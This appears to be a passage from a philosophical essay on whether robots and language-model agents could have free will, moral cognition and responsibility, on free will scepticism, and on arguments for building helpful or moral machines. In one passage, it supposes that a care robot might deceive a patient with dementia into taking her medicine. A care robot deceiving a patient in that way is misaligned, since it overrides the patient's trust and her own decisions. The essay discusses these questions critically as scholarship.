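That kind of explanation assumes alternative possibilities. To explain why the attentive robot called a nurse, we say that it had several options, compared them in light of its goal and took one. Without those options, there would be no choice to explain between calling the nurse and continuing to lift. The robot's range of options may be much narrower than a person's, and List allows that judgements of free will may come in degrees.

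Engineers could test causal control by experiment. They could change only the robot's representation of the patient's pain and see whether the robot goes on lifting. Then they could restore that representation, vary the bed and the lighting, and see whether the robot still stops. If it went on lifting in the first test and stopped in the second, both counterfactuals would be true of it.

A robot that passed these tests might still have given the harmful dose without exercising free will. If a valve had stuck open, nothing the robot believed or wanted would have made any difference, and the overdose would no more be its free action than a muscle spasm is a person's. But if the robot had wrongly recorded that the patient missed her tablets and given them to her again, its belief and its goal would have made the difference, so on List's account it would have given the dose freely. A nurse who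 made the same honest mistake might still have a good excuse.

### Language-model agents

List does not claim that any present system has free will, but Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, claims that agents combining a large language model with units for memory, planning and carrying out plans do. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and changes its tactics in response to feedback. Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he concluded that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume they have free will if we want to understand and predict what they do.

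The drone helps us work out what the conditions imply, but it is fictional, so it is not evidence about real machines. Voyager is better evidence. Suppose it stops looking for iron and builds a shelter because night is falling. Its goals and its picture of the game explain this naturally, while someone trying to explain it from the model's internal arithmetic would struggle even to describe what happened.

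The main doubt about intentional agency is whether a language model has stable beliefs. Emily Bender and her co-authors called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021 because they produce text that fits statistical patterns in their training data. List acknowledges that a model may contradict itself when different users ask it the same question. But he cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that individual units inside language models reliably encoded places and times. Their finding supports the view that the models represent the world, but it doesn't show that these representations guide what an agent does.

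Alternative possibilities are easier to establish. If Voyager's goals best explain why it built a shelter, then that explanation already assumes that it could have looked for iron instead. Voyager's actions are moves in a game, but they are still choices, just as a chess player's moves are.

Present agents are probably most open to challenge on causal control. Suppose an agent has the goal of finishing a task safely, but a trivial rewording of its instructions leads it to do something reckless. Its action changed even though its goal was the same and the circumstances were similar, so the goal was not the difference-making cause. Experiments can test how often this happens, and the answer may vary between agents and tasks.

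Another objection is that these systems act only when someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see their agency as part of a collaboration in which humans start and supervise the work. List replies that a system may exercise free will while it is active and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. His reply would also apply to a language-model agent that works on a long task without further instructions. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, questions whether language models are agents at all, and proposes calling a system an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

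Martela says that his agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but would drop this distinction. He worries that "functional" makes machines' free will sound inferior to a physical kind that perhaps only humans have. List thinks there is no physical kind. In his view, free will belongs to agents as such, and humans have it in the same sense as artificial agents would. He also attributes it to the whole system, so if Voyager has free will, neither the computer nor the language model inside it does, just as free will belongs to a person and not to her brain.

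### Does explaining something as an agent make it one?

A critic of List can accept that talk of beliefs and goals is a useful shorthand for what a robot does and still deny that the robot has any, just as people say that a printer hates them without concluding that it has feelings. Dennett's version of the intentional stance is especially open to this objection. On his account, anything whose behavior we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and goals to it is an agent by definition, so whether something is an agent seems to depend on the observer.

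List replies that a good explanation is evidence of agency but does not create it. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give her that ability. Physicists believe in gravity because its existence explains how bodies move, and List thinks we can infer in the same way that a system is really an agent. He adds that even a complete description of a machine's algorithm doesn't make it false to describe the machine as an agent, just as a neuroscientist's description of a voter's brain doesn't show that the voter had no reasons.

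The reply depends on how much better the explanation in terms of agency has to be. In an earlier version of the paper, List (2024) asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent. The later version requires only good explanatory reasons. More machines will pass this weaker test, but passing it is weaker evidence that they are really agents. List also says that we may attribute free will to a machine so complex that other kinds of explanation are practically infeasible. But those explanations may become feasible with faster computers, and whether a robot has free will shouldn't depend on which computers engineers have.

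List's account of causes gives him a better argument. Even an engineer who could follow every operation in the attentive robot might find that its behaviour varies systematically with its goal and not with any one exact state of its memory. That would be a fact about the robot, and it wouldn't depend on what the engineer could calculate.

None of this requires the robot to be conscious, and consciousness was the last argument left to libertarians who want to exclude machines. List treats free will as something an observer can establish from outside. He thinks even a "philosophical zombie", a hypothetical being that behaves just as we do but experiences nothing, could have it. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a structural ambiguity in his framework and draws on Kane's work about whether an agent is the true origin of its acts. The paper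 also cites a 2015 study by Shepherd in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. That finding counts against List's claim that his conditions capture the commonsense understanding of free will, although what most people think cannot settle what free will requires.

### Moral cognition

Even if the attentive robot has free will in List's sense, it may not be accountable. List thinks that moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will. In his view, great apes plausibly have free will, but animals largely lack moral cognition. A defender of the status argument could therefore replace premise 3 with the claim that robots lack moral cognition. Robots would still not be accountable, but moral understanding, rather than free will, would set humans apart.

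*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) summarises List's fuller 2021 account of responsible agency. On this account, a responsible agent must meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and must also be able to make normative judgements about its options and respond correctly to them. List thinks a company can make these judgements through its compliance department or ethics committee. Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed giving robots a component that checks each action against an ethical code, but this would not be enough for moral judgement. An ethics committee consists of people who can already tell right from wrong, whereas such a component cannot judge whether the code is any good.

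Moral cognition in a machine would be hard to recognise. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Moor's full ethical agents are generally competent to justify their ethical judgements. A robot's justifications would be some evidence of moral cognition, but weak evidence if the robot had learned from human-written text, which already contains many justifications.

We would learn more from tests that separate understanding from imitation. Suppose the manager of the care home tells the robot that it may now handle patients roughly. A robot that only follows the rules it is given would start doing so, whereas one that understood why roughness is wrong would object or refuse. Designers could train a robot to refuse in this case, so the tests would have to include situations unlike any in its training. Its judgements should change when a morally relevant fact changes,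 such as whether the patient consented, and stay the same when only her name changes. They should also control its conduct, so if investigators could change the robot's judgement that an act is wrong, its behaviour should change too.

Dennett adds a requirement in an essay about HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Sullins reports that Dennett thinks a machine like HAL could have a guilty mind and so be a murderer, but that to be culpable it would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. A care robot with this capacity might notice that its goal of keeping the ward quiet was leading it to sedate people who only wanted company, and want to stop having that goal. If it then changed its conduct without being told to, that would be much better evidence of moral cognition than years of lifting patients gently. Dennett did not think any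 machine of the time had this capacity, but he saw no reason why a later one could not.

### Moral agents without free will

Other philosophers argue that a robot can be a moral agent without having free will. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate moral agency from responsibility. They define an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system qualifies depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and morally evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for a care robot on a ward is a maximum dose, the robot becomes evil the first time it exceeds that dose, even after years of being good. Calling the robot evil only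 classifies what it did and doesn't imply that it deserves blame.

Floridi and Sanders therefore do not dispute premise 3. They use "moral agent" for anything that can do good or evil, whether or not it can act for moral reasons, and they think free will requires special inner states that only humans and perhaps superhuman beings have. List sees more agreement than this suggests, because Floridi and Sanders also say that artificial agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But that is the classical compatibilist test, and the agoraphobic man passes it even though he is not free to go outside.

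Sullins builds on their view but asks more of a robot. It must be autonomous in the engineer's sense that nobody else directly controls it. Its behaviour must be complex enough that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. And that behaviour must make sense only if we suppose that the robot has a responsibility to someone. A robot nurse would qualify if we could explain its conduct only by saying that it believes it has a duty to care for its patients. An apparent belief is enough for Sullins. List wants the capacities to be real, so he could accept Sullins's evidence and still ask whether it shows that they are.

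Sullins compares robots to guide dogs. People praise both the trainer and the dog, and he thinks a good dog deserves some of the praise. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, challenges the analogy. Even if the analogy holds, it supports less than Sullins needs, since we can admire a dog without thinking it understands its duty. Sullins says no machine at the time he wrote could do what his robot nurse does. For less capable machines, he thinks most of the praise or blame belongs to the people who own and operate them, as it does with guard dogs.

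He also describes a view that reverses premises 2 and 3. Joseph Emile Nadeau argued that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only a being that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover can do this. Human brains have no such prover, he argued, so robots would be the first free agents on earth. Bringsjord's PERI also ran on a theorem prover, but Bringsjord concluded the opposite. Nadeau's standard is implausibly strict because it would excuse every human wrongdoer.

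Gogoshin argues that robots could be responsible members of the moral community, based on how people hold one another responsible. Gogoshin follows P. F. Strawson, who held in "Freedom and Resentment" that a responsible agent is a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Gogoshin points out that people cannot see one another's motives. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and when they ask why someone did wrong, the answer is often a rationalisation. Blame works mostly by hurting the person blamed, so a man who breaks his promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match may keep his word next time just to avoid the friend's resentment.

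Gogoshin infers that our practices reflect and encourage only the ability to behave reliably as moral rules require. A robot with this ability would be a responsible agent and so, on Strawson's picture, a member of the moral community. Gogoshin assumes that engineers can get a robot to follow moral norms in varied situations, and leaves it to others to show this. Gogoshin doesn't think that such a robot would be morally autonomous in Kant's sense, or that being responsible would by itself give it the rights that sentient beings or persons may have.

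The argument moves too quickly from what people can observe to what they care about. A doctor may have only symptoms to examine, but she is trying to learn about the disease. Similarly, people judge motives from behaviour because the motives matter to them, and they stop resenting an injury when they learn it was an accident. Gogoshin replies that motives mainly affect how we decide on punishment, but punishment is one of the areas where accountability matters most.

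Gogoshin also sets aside the sense of responsibility in which a wrongdoer deserves blame, which is the sense premise 1 uses. A rule-abiding robot could therefore be responsible in Gogoshin's weaker sense without being accountable in the sense the status argument requires. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the ability that makes someone responsible. Oddly, a nurse who stole from her patients every week would then fall outside the moral community, while a robot that worked beside her and never stole would belong to it.

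## The view that nobody deserves blame

Free will sceptics think that a nurse who steals from her patients no more deserves blame than a robot would. They reject premise 2 of the status argument, which says that humans have the free will that accountability requires, but they accept that people deliberate and act on their decisions. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) agrees with Dennett that people in a deterministic world could still shape and control what they do. He denies only that they would have the further control needed to deserve blame.

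### The Basic Argument

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, gives an argument for scepticism that does not depend on whether determinism is true. He calls it the Basic Argument. He argues that people could be truly responsible for their actions only if they had made themselves what they are, which nobody can do.

Suppose a nurse wants to finish her round, so she gives a patient his tablets without checking the chart, and he gets a second dose of a drug he has already had. Applied to her, the argument runs as follows:

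1. The nurse skipped the check for a reason, and that reason moved her because of how she was mentally. She cared more about finishing than about a small risk.
2. So to be truly responsible for skipping the check, she must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for being like that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
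4. She could make such a choice only in the light of values she already had. Call them P1.
5. So she must also be truly responsible for P1, which means that she must have chosen P1 in the light of still earlier values, P2.
6. The same is true of P2, and so on. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
7. So she is not truly responsible for skipping the check.

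On this view, people can still change. The nurse might take a course on patient safety and become more careful. But whether she enrolled and how much she learned would depend on what she was already like, which goes back to genes and a childhood she did not choose.

Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean a kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible for God to send some people justly to heaven for ever and others to hell. He says many atheists have believed in it too. He thinks that without true responsibility, punishing the nurse for her carelessness is ultimately no fairer than punishing her for the colour of her hair.

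Robert Kane answers that people do make themselves, when they are torn between duty and desire and nothing determines which will win. Strawson replies that if the nurse's effort to do her duty could have gone either way, she is merely lucky when it succeeds. Other philosophers picture a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides whether to follow it. But that self's decisions would depend on what it is like, so we would still have to ask who made it that way.

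Strawson reports that only two of his students in fifteen years rejected the argument. He thinks that accepting it changes very little about how choices feel. In his example, you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you see someone collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems entirely up to you, even if you are convinced that you are not ultimately responsible for it. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, Strawson says that the impossibility of ultimate responsibility can be proved with complete certainty, but admits that he cannot really accept it himself.

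### Neither determinism nor chance

Pereboom reaches scepticism by ruling out the rival accounts of free will. He calls his position hard incompatibilism. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, he and the philosopher Gregg Caruso defend it and reject compatibilism because they see no relevant difference between an act determined by natural causes and one determined by a manipulator.

Pereboom and Caruso object that event-causal libertarianism makes the agent disappear. If nothing determines whether the nurse's reasons to check the chart or her reasons to skip it will prevail, then nothing about her settles what she does. Van Inwagen raised the same difficulty with Alice's replayed decision, but Pereboom and Caruso conclude from it that such a person would not deserve blame. They grant that agent causation could in theory give the nurse enough control, but they reject it because they think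 it conflicts with our best physical theories. Their scepticism is therefore less secure than Strawson's, since a change in physics could undermine it, but they don't have to claim that free will is impossible in principle.

Pereboom and Caruso do not rely on Benjamin Libet's brain experiments. In 1983, Libet and his colleagues found that people became aware of an intention to move about 200 milliseconds before moving, but 350 to 400 milliseconds after a build-up of brain activity had begun. Some scientists inferred that conscious decisions don't cause our actions. Pereboom and Caruso think the build-up may be only an urge or a preparation to act. They add that the volunteers had already formed a conscious intention to move at some point, when they received their instructions. The experiments therefore do little to support or weaken premise 2.

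The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a third argument, Neil Levy's, which fits negligence especially well. The nurse may have skipped the check because she is a careless person, which would be bad luck in her genes and upbringing, or because her attention wandered at the wrong moment, which would be bad luck that evening. She may have worked on her carelessness over the years, but whether she did, and whether it helped, would also have depended on her character and on chance. Levy argues that this further luck can't cancel the effects of the earlier luck.

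### What sceptics keep

If nobody deserves blame, a judge cannot justify a sentence by saying that the offender deserves to suffer. But Caruso and Pereboom (2022) keep the parts of moral practice that aim at future protection, reconciliation and moral formation, which means helping a wrongdoer become better. The nurse's manager may still ask why she skipped the check, tell her that it was wrong and ask her to change, as *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on Pereboom's work, explains. The nurse is a suitable person to talk to in this way because she can respond to reasons. Many compatibilists think this capacity is also the main thing that makes people deserve blame, while Pereboom and Caruso think it only makes the conversation worth having.

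Sceptics also still accept what Bruce Waller calls take-charge responsibility. A nurse can be in charge of a ward, and value being in charge, without deserving blame when something goes wrong.

Pereboom and Caruso propose a model based on quarantine for dealing with dangerous people. Someone with a deadly infection may have done nothing wrong, yet others may isolate him to protect themselves. In the same way, they argue, a society may detain a violent criminal even though he doesn't deserve to suffer. They base this on the right of self-defence rather than on overall benefit, because aiming only at overall benefit might justify framing an innocent person to deter others. According to *The Big Minority View*, the American lawyer Clarence Darrow made a similar proposal in 1924, that society should isolate offenders "not in anger but in pity".

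The comparison with quarantine means that a society must use the least restrictive measure that gives adequate protection, so a shoplifter might be monitored but not detained. It must also try to rehabilitate the people it detains, as doctors try to cure patients in quarantine, and it may not make their lives harder than safety requires. Caruso places the model within public health, where quarantine is a last resort. Most of the work would go into preventing crime by reducing poverty and improving education and mental health care.

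If danger alone justifies detention, the state might lock up someone who has never hurt anybody. Pereboom and Caruso reply that people have a right to liberty, that present tests for violent tendencies are unreliable and that governments would probably misuse the power. But they concede that detention might be justified if a future test made serious violence virtually certain and nothing milder would prevent it. This is a weakness of the model, because a system based on desert at least requires that the person has done something wrong.

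### The nurse and the care robot

Suppose the care robot makes the same mistake as the nurse, because it wrongly recorded that the patient had missed his tablets. Sceptics would ask what protects the patients, what would stop the mistake happening again and what would restore the patient's trust, rather than whether the robot or the nurse deserves to suffer for it.

To protect the patients, the home could stop both the nurse and the robot from giving out drugs until it understands what happened. The limit on restrictive measures would then favour supervising the nurse over dismissing her, since losing her work would harm her. The limit would protect the robot too, but only if it is a moral patient. If it has no interests of its own, the home can put it in storage without wronging it.

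Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, argues that AI systems, unlike humans, are easy to reform. Engineers could correct the robot's fault, perhaps in every robot of the same model, while the nurse has to understand why the check matters and remember it when tired. This is probably too optimistic about machines that learn from data, because correcting one behaviour can disturb another.

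Reconciliation is harder for the robot. The nurse can apologise to the patient and mean it. Gogoshin notes that Pereboom's aims depend on an agent's ability to respond to reasons, and expects many people to remain dissatisfied even with a robot that changed its behaviour when people expressed disappointment. But human wrongdoers often leave people dissatisfied too, and a manager who demands an apology from the nurse can't also demand genuine remorse.

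Gogoshin recommends treating each mistake as information about the whole process, an approach Waller illustrates with the carmaker Toyota. Toyota once fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so they hid small problems until these became large ones. It later adopted this approach to the problems workers reported, and Waller credits the change with the company's reputation for quality. He says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change. On the ward, investigators would ask whether the round was too long for one nurse and whether the screen displayed earlier doses clearly. The same badly designed screen might have misled both the nurse and the robot, and blaming either would leave it in place.

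The one remaining difference is that the nurse can understand what was wrong with her conduct and change it for that reason, whereas the robot, as described so far, only needs a repair. A robot with the moral cognition that List describes could do what she does.

### What this does to the status argument

If the sceptics are right, premise 3 is true but doesn't help the status argument. Robots lack the free will that deserved blame requires, but so do humans, so desert cannot set humans above robots. Sceptics can even accept List's account of free will, because it defines free will without reference to morality. A sceptic could accept that both the nurse and a future robot have free will in List's sense and still deny that either deserves blame.

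Even if nobody deserves blame, humans might still have a special status because they are sentient or because they can reason about right and wrong. But anyone who thinks so has to argue from those traits rather than from free will.

A defender could instead reply that people are still accountable in the forward-looking sense. This would save the claim that humans are accountable, but it would make premise 1 false, since sceptics think forward-looking responsibility doesn't require the disputed kind of free will. Any robot that could respond to moral reasons would also count as accountable.

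Scepticism may also affect the obligation argument. If "ought" implies "can", and nobody in a deterministic world can do otherwise, then people who fail to build helpful robots could not have built them, so it is false that they ought to have. Pereboom and Caruso reply that sceptics who gave up judgements of obligation could still call actions good or bad, and that this is enough for morality. Relieving suffering would still be good, but these sceptics would have to restate the argument without saying that we are obliged to do it.

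### Does blame require self-creation?

To decide whether the nurse is to blame, most people would ask whether she knew the rule, had time to check and was well enough to work, not whether she had created her own character. Compatibilists conclude that ordinary accountability never required self-creation, so they reject step 2 of the Basic Argument. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* notes that John Martin Fischer calls demands of this kind "metaphysical megalomania". Experiments give the compatibilists some support. Gogoshin cites studies, beginning with one by Nahmias and colleagues in 2005, in which people held someone responsible for a concrete, vicious act even when they believed that earlier causes had determined it.

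Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation, and that the Basic Argument is therefore unpersuasive. For example, people blame a cruel man without asking where his cruelty came from, but many blame him less when they learn that his parents mistreated him.

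Strawson's story of heaven and hell also makes his argument easier to resist. Few people think that the careless nurse deserves hell, so proving that nobody could deserve hell leaves open whether she deserves a rebuke. But this reply fails against Pereboom, who denies that she deserves even a rebuke merely for what she did. A compatibilist still has to explain why it would be fair to make her suffer at all for a fault that came entirely from things outside her control, if her suffering helped nobody. Some answer that her decision could be up to her even though her character was not. Defenders of the Basic Argument find it hard to believe that she could be responsible for an act when nothing that contributed to it was up to her.

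*Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* reaches a more cautious conclusion. Each sceptical argument has a plausible answer, but nobody can be confident that all the arguments fail, so we should be less sure that people are responsible in this sense. This seems reasonable, and even this milder doubt weakens the status argument, which depends on premise 2.

### Reasons and repairs

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may be owed something that a mere mechanism isn't owed. Michael Corrado objects that the quarantine model treats dangerous people who can respond to reasons just like those who can't, as if all crime were an illness. In *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors give Alex, a violent criminal, a nausea-inducing drug while showing him violent films, so that he will associate violence with nausea. The philosopher Herbert Morris objects that this kind of therapy changes the criminal without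 offering him reasons he could accept for himself.

Pereboom and Caruso agree that treatment should appeal to reasons wherever possible. They describe a programme in Vermont in which prisoners told a group about an offence and what they had been thinking at the time. The group helped them find distortions in their thinking, such as the idea that the victim was to blame. Of the 28 offenders who took part, 50% later faced a new charge, compared with about 71% of the 96 who did not. The treated group was small and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is only modest evidence that the programme worked. Pereboom and Caruso also allow some treatments that bypass reasoning. For example, a drug that calms uncontrollable anger may restore someone's ability to respond to reasons.

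This offers some help to people who defend a special status for humans. An engineer who rewrites the care robot's memory does it no obvious wrong. A hospital that secretly drugged the nurse to make her check every chart would wrong her, even if it worked, because she could have understood an explanation and nobody gave her one. This difference in how we may treat them doesn't depend on what either deserves.

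But a robot might one day understand such an explanation too. If the care robot could see why the missed-dose record mattered and change its conduct for that reason, its makers would need a justification for rewriting its memory without consulting it. The ability to follow reasons also can't be the only thing that protects people from such treatment, because some patients on the ward have lost that ability, and the staff still must not treat them as machines to be adjusted.

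## The view that we are obliged to build helpful robots

Patients on a hospital ward need lifting, medicine and company, whether or not anyone deserves blame for what happens there. The obligation argument is that because people have needs like these, we ought to build robots that can meet them. But a duty to help someone is not obviously a duty to invent something that would help, and defenders of such duties disagree about how far they go. Some ask only that employers use a machine when it would keep a worker out of danger, while others think humans should build their own successors and then die out.

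### The drowning child

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Saving the child would muddy your clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that you must do it. Singer explained this with a general principle: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He argued that it makes no difference whether the person in danger is nearby or in another country, or whether other people could help too. He concluded that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief than most of them do.

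Singer wrote about aid, but his principle covers any way of preventing harm, including building machines. Untreated pain and neglect are very bad. If engineers could build robots that prevented much of this harm, without sacrificing anything of comparable importance, they ought to build them, and the rest of us ought to help pay.

But wading into the pond will almost certainly save the child, whereas research may fail. Suppose a research programme would cost as much as treating 10,000 patients now, and has a one in ten chance of producing a robot that would help 100,000. On average it would help as many people as the treatment, but the patients in pain today would get nothing. The principle also doesn't favour machines over other kinds of help. If a care home could prevent the same suffering by hiring more nurses, that would fulfil the duty just as well.

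The usual objection to Singer's principle is that it demands too much, because there is always another child to save and almost any luxury is less important than a life. Singer also offered a weaker version, which requires us to prevent very bad things only when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. The objection has less force when governments take on the duty, since they can spread the cost of a robot programme over millions of taxpayers.

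A harder problem, which Tonkens raised, is that the billions needed to develop moral machines might do more good in health care or public education. Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that we can pay for both, and that nobody expects every research project to do more good than all the alternatives. This is a fair defence of people who want to build such machines, but it doesn't show that anyone has to. On Singer's principle, if vaccines would prevent more suffering than robots for the same money, spending it on robots gives up something of comparable importance. The duty to build robots therefore depends on how much suffering they relieve.

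### Strawser and unnecessary risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended a narrower duty in "Moral Predators" (2010). Under his principle of unnecessary risk, anyone who orders another person to do something worthwhile must not expose that person to a risk of death unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that nothing safer could. For example, if an army has a robot that can defuse a roadside bomb as well as a soldier can, it would be wrong to send the soldier. Strawser concluded that, other things being equal, armed forces with a justified mission ought to use remotely piloted aircraft instead of putting pilots in danger.

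Critics answer that other things are not equal, because leaders may start wars more readily when none of their own soldiers will die. A defender can reply that body armour and field hospitals also make war less deadly for the side that has them, and nobody thinks soldiers should go without. This is a good reply if remote aircraft have only a small effect on decisions about war. If the effect is large, other things are not equal, and Strawser's principle no longer requires their use.

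The same reasoning applies on the ward. Nurses can injure their backs lifting patients and can catch infections from them. If the home owns a robot that lifts just as gently, the manager ought to use it for the heaviest patients. The risks to nurses are mostly smaller than those to soldiers, but the manager is still asking nurses to take them. If a frightened patient needs a human hand, however, the robot does not do the job as well as a nurse.

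Strawser's principle is probably harder to reject than Singer's. An employer who sends a worker into needless danger comes close to harming her, and most people think that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty of beneficence. But the principle applies only to the means a commander already has, so it creates a duty to use a machine, not to invent one. A soldier who defused bombs before anyone had built a suitable robot could not complain that his commander broke it. A duty to invent would need a further premise, perhaps that an organisation that keeps sending people into danger ought to spend something on finding a safer way. That seems plausible for a mining company, for example, but it creates a duty only for those who impose the danger and only up to a reasonable cost. It also gives nobody a reason to build an ethical robot, since a remote-controlled bomb-disposal machine makes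 no moral decisions.

### Safe machines or moral machines

A robot that works alone on a ward has to make such decisions, and some roboticists conclude that we should build "artificial moral agents". Formosa and Ryan use the term for a machine that takes in its surroundings, makes ethical judgements and acts on them in new situations, without a human directing it at the time. They mainly defend what Moor calls explicit ethical agents, which need neither consciousness nor free will, so they are not claiming that the machine would be accountable.

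In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined seven reasons for building artificial moral agents, rejected them all, and called for safe machines instead. Formosa and Ryan answered each of their objections.

One of the seven reasons is that such machines are inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals and nurseries, where they will need moral skills. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that almost any machine can hurt someone, so by this reasoning even a toaster would need moral skills. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need them but deny that this holds for every machine. They also admit that we have no reason to build something just because it is inevitable.

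The central dispute is about preventing harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a lift door needs a sensor to stop it closing on people, not a capacity for moral judgement. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

- **Rescue:** A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- **Conflicts between people:** A robot nurse with too little medicine for everyone has to decide who gets it.
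- **Conflicts between safety and other values:** A patient may refuse a drug that would be good for her, and a robot concerned only with safety would keep trying to make her take it.

Even then, they think a machine needs moral judgement only where leaving the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

The patient who refuses her medicine is their best example, because the robot has to weigh her reasons against the risk to her health. Some of their other examples are weaker. They consider a driverless car a simple moral agent if it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. But the car applies one rule that its designers chose, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reasonably call that rule a safety feature. In cases like this, the two sides may disagree more about words than about what engineers should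 build.

Another of the seven reasons is complexity. If nobody can predict what a robot will do, it may need moral competence to keep its behaviour within bounds. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such a machine operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it can't hurt anyone because it only plays Go. Robbins later called a similar approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a closed box, so it can't hit anyone. The equivalent for driverless cars would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people everywhere else would still have to rely on human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that an animal could get into the zone. Envelopment seems even less suitable for a care robot, because its work largely involves touching people.

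Two of the reasons give little support to either side. Some people hope that moral machines would win public trust, but Formosa and Ryan concede that such machines might lose it. A machine that makes its own judgements is harder to predict, and a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Others hope that moral machines would refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking, and ask what should happen when a woman who has had a few drinks is trying to escape a violent partner. They think this shows that it is unclear what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car that can't consider her situation is no better. That is true, but a car that could consider it would also have to decide whether to believe her.

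A more ambitious reason is that machines could become better than us at morality, since they are fast and never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this assumes moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts regardless of what anyone thinks. Formosa and Ryan say it doesn't. In an emergency a human driver acts on instinct, whereas a car might have time to take moral considerations into account, and it is better to do so before deciding who lives. This argument is only partly convincing, because a machine that considers everything but weighs it badly may do worse than a driver with good instincts.

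Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also fear that people would lose their moral skills if machines made their decisions for them. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously, especially in care work, but they think it would be perverse to reject better decisions just to keep making worse ones. They add that people would still exercise moral judgement in their relationships and in deciding how to live.

The last reason is that trying to build moral machines would teach us about morality. Anderson and Anderson claim that their program found a principle of medical ethics that was implicit in experts' judgements but that nobody had stated. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think we would learn more from human psychology. Formosa and Ryan say we can study both, but the hope of learning something only gives us a reason to do research and doesn't oblige us to put robots on wards.

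Formosa and Ryan conclude that we have strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents for some purposes. Their best arguments are conditional. For example, if a robot will care for people without supervision, it should be able to recognise when a patient's refusal matters more than her safety. Whether we ought to have such robots at all depends on something like Singer's principle.

### Dietrich's argument for replacement

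The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, thinks that we have a duty to build machines that are morally better than we are and then to let them take our place. He first published the argument in 2001. It has five steps:

1. We do terrible things to one another and to other animals, and we ought not to, so we have a duty to become more moral.
2. Evolution has given humans tendencies that limit how moral we can become.
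3. We could build machines that have our intelligence, and sympathy as well, but not those tendencies.
4. So we ought to build them.
5. Once they exist, our own existence will be at best pointless and at worst harmful, so we ought to let ourselves die out.

Dietrich says that moral growth depends on what he calls the Copernican turn. Copernicus showed that the earth is not the centre of the universe, and a child who grows up morally learns the same about herself. She sees that other people have hopes and pains like hers, and that since she matters, they matter too. Dietrich argues that humans never complete this turn because evolution gave us strong preferences for our relatives, for our own group and for mating. He blames these preferences for child abuse by stepfathers, for racism and for rape. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), a popular version of the argument, he adds the damage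 that humans do to other species. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be extinct within a century if people kept destroying the biosphere at the same rate.

Free will plays no part in this argument. Dietrich calls humans "quasi-moral, meat machines" and never asks whether our replacements would choose freely or deserve praise. He thinks they would be better than us because they would care about others and do less harm. Someone who accepted every premise of the status argument might therefore still have to accept his conclusion, unless she could show that accountability makes humans worth keeping.

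Step 1 is plausible, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. A duty to become more moral is a duty to improve our own conduct, and we don't fulfil it by making something else that behaves well. A cruel man who raises a kind daughter is still cruel. Dietrich needs a different premise, perhaps that we ought to bring about a world with as little wrongdoing as possible. Many people reject that premise because it seems to permit terrible acts as a means to that end.

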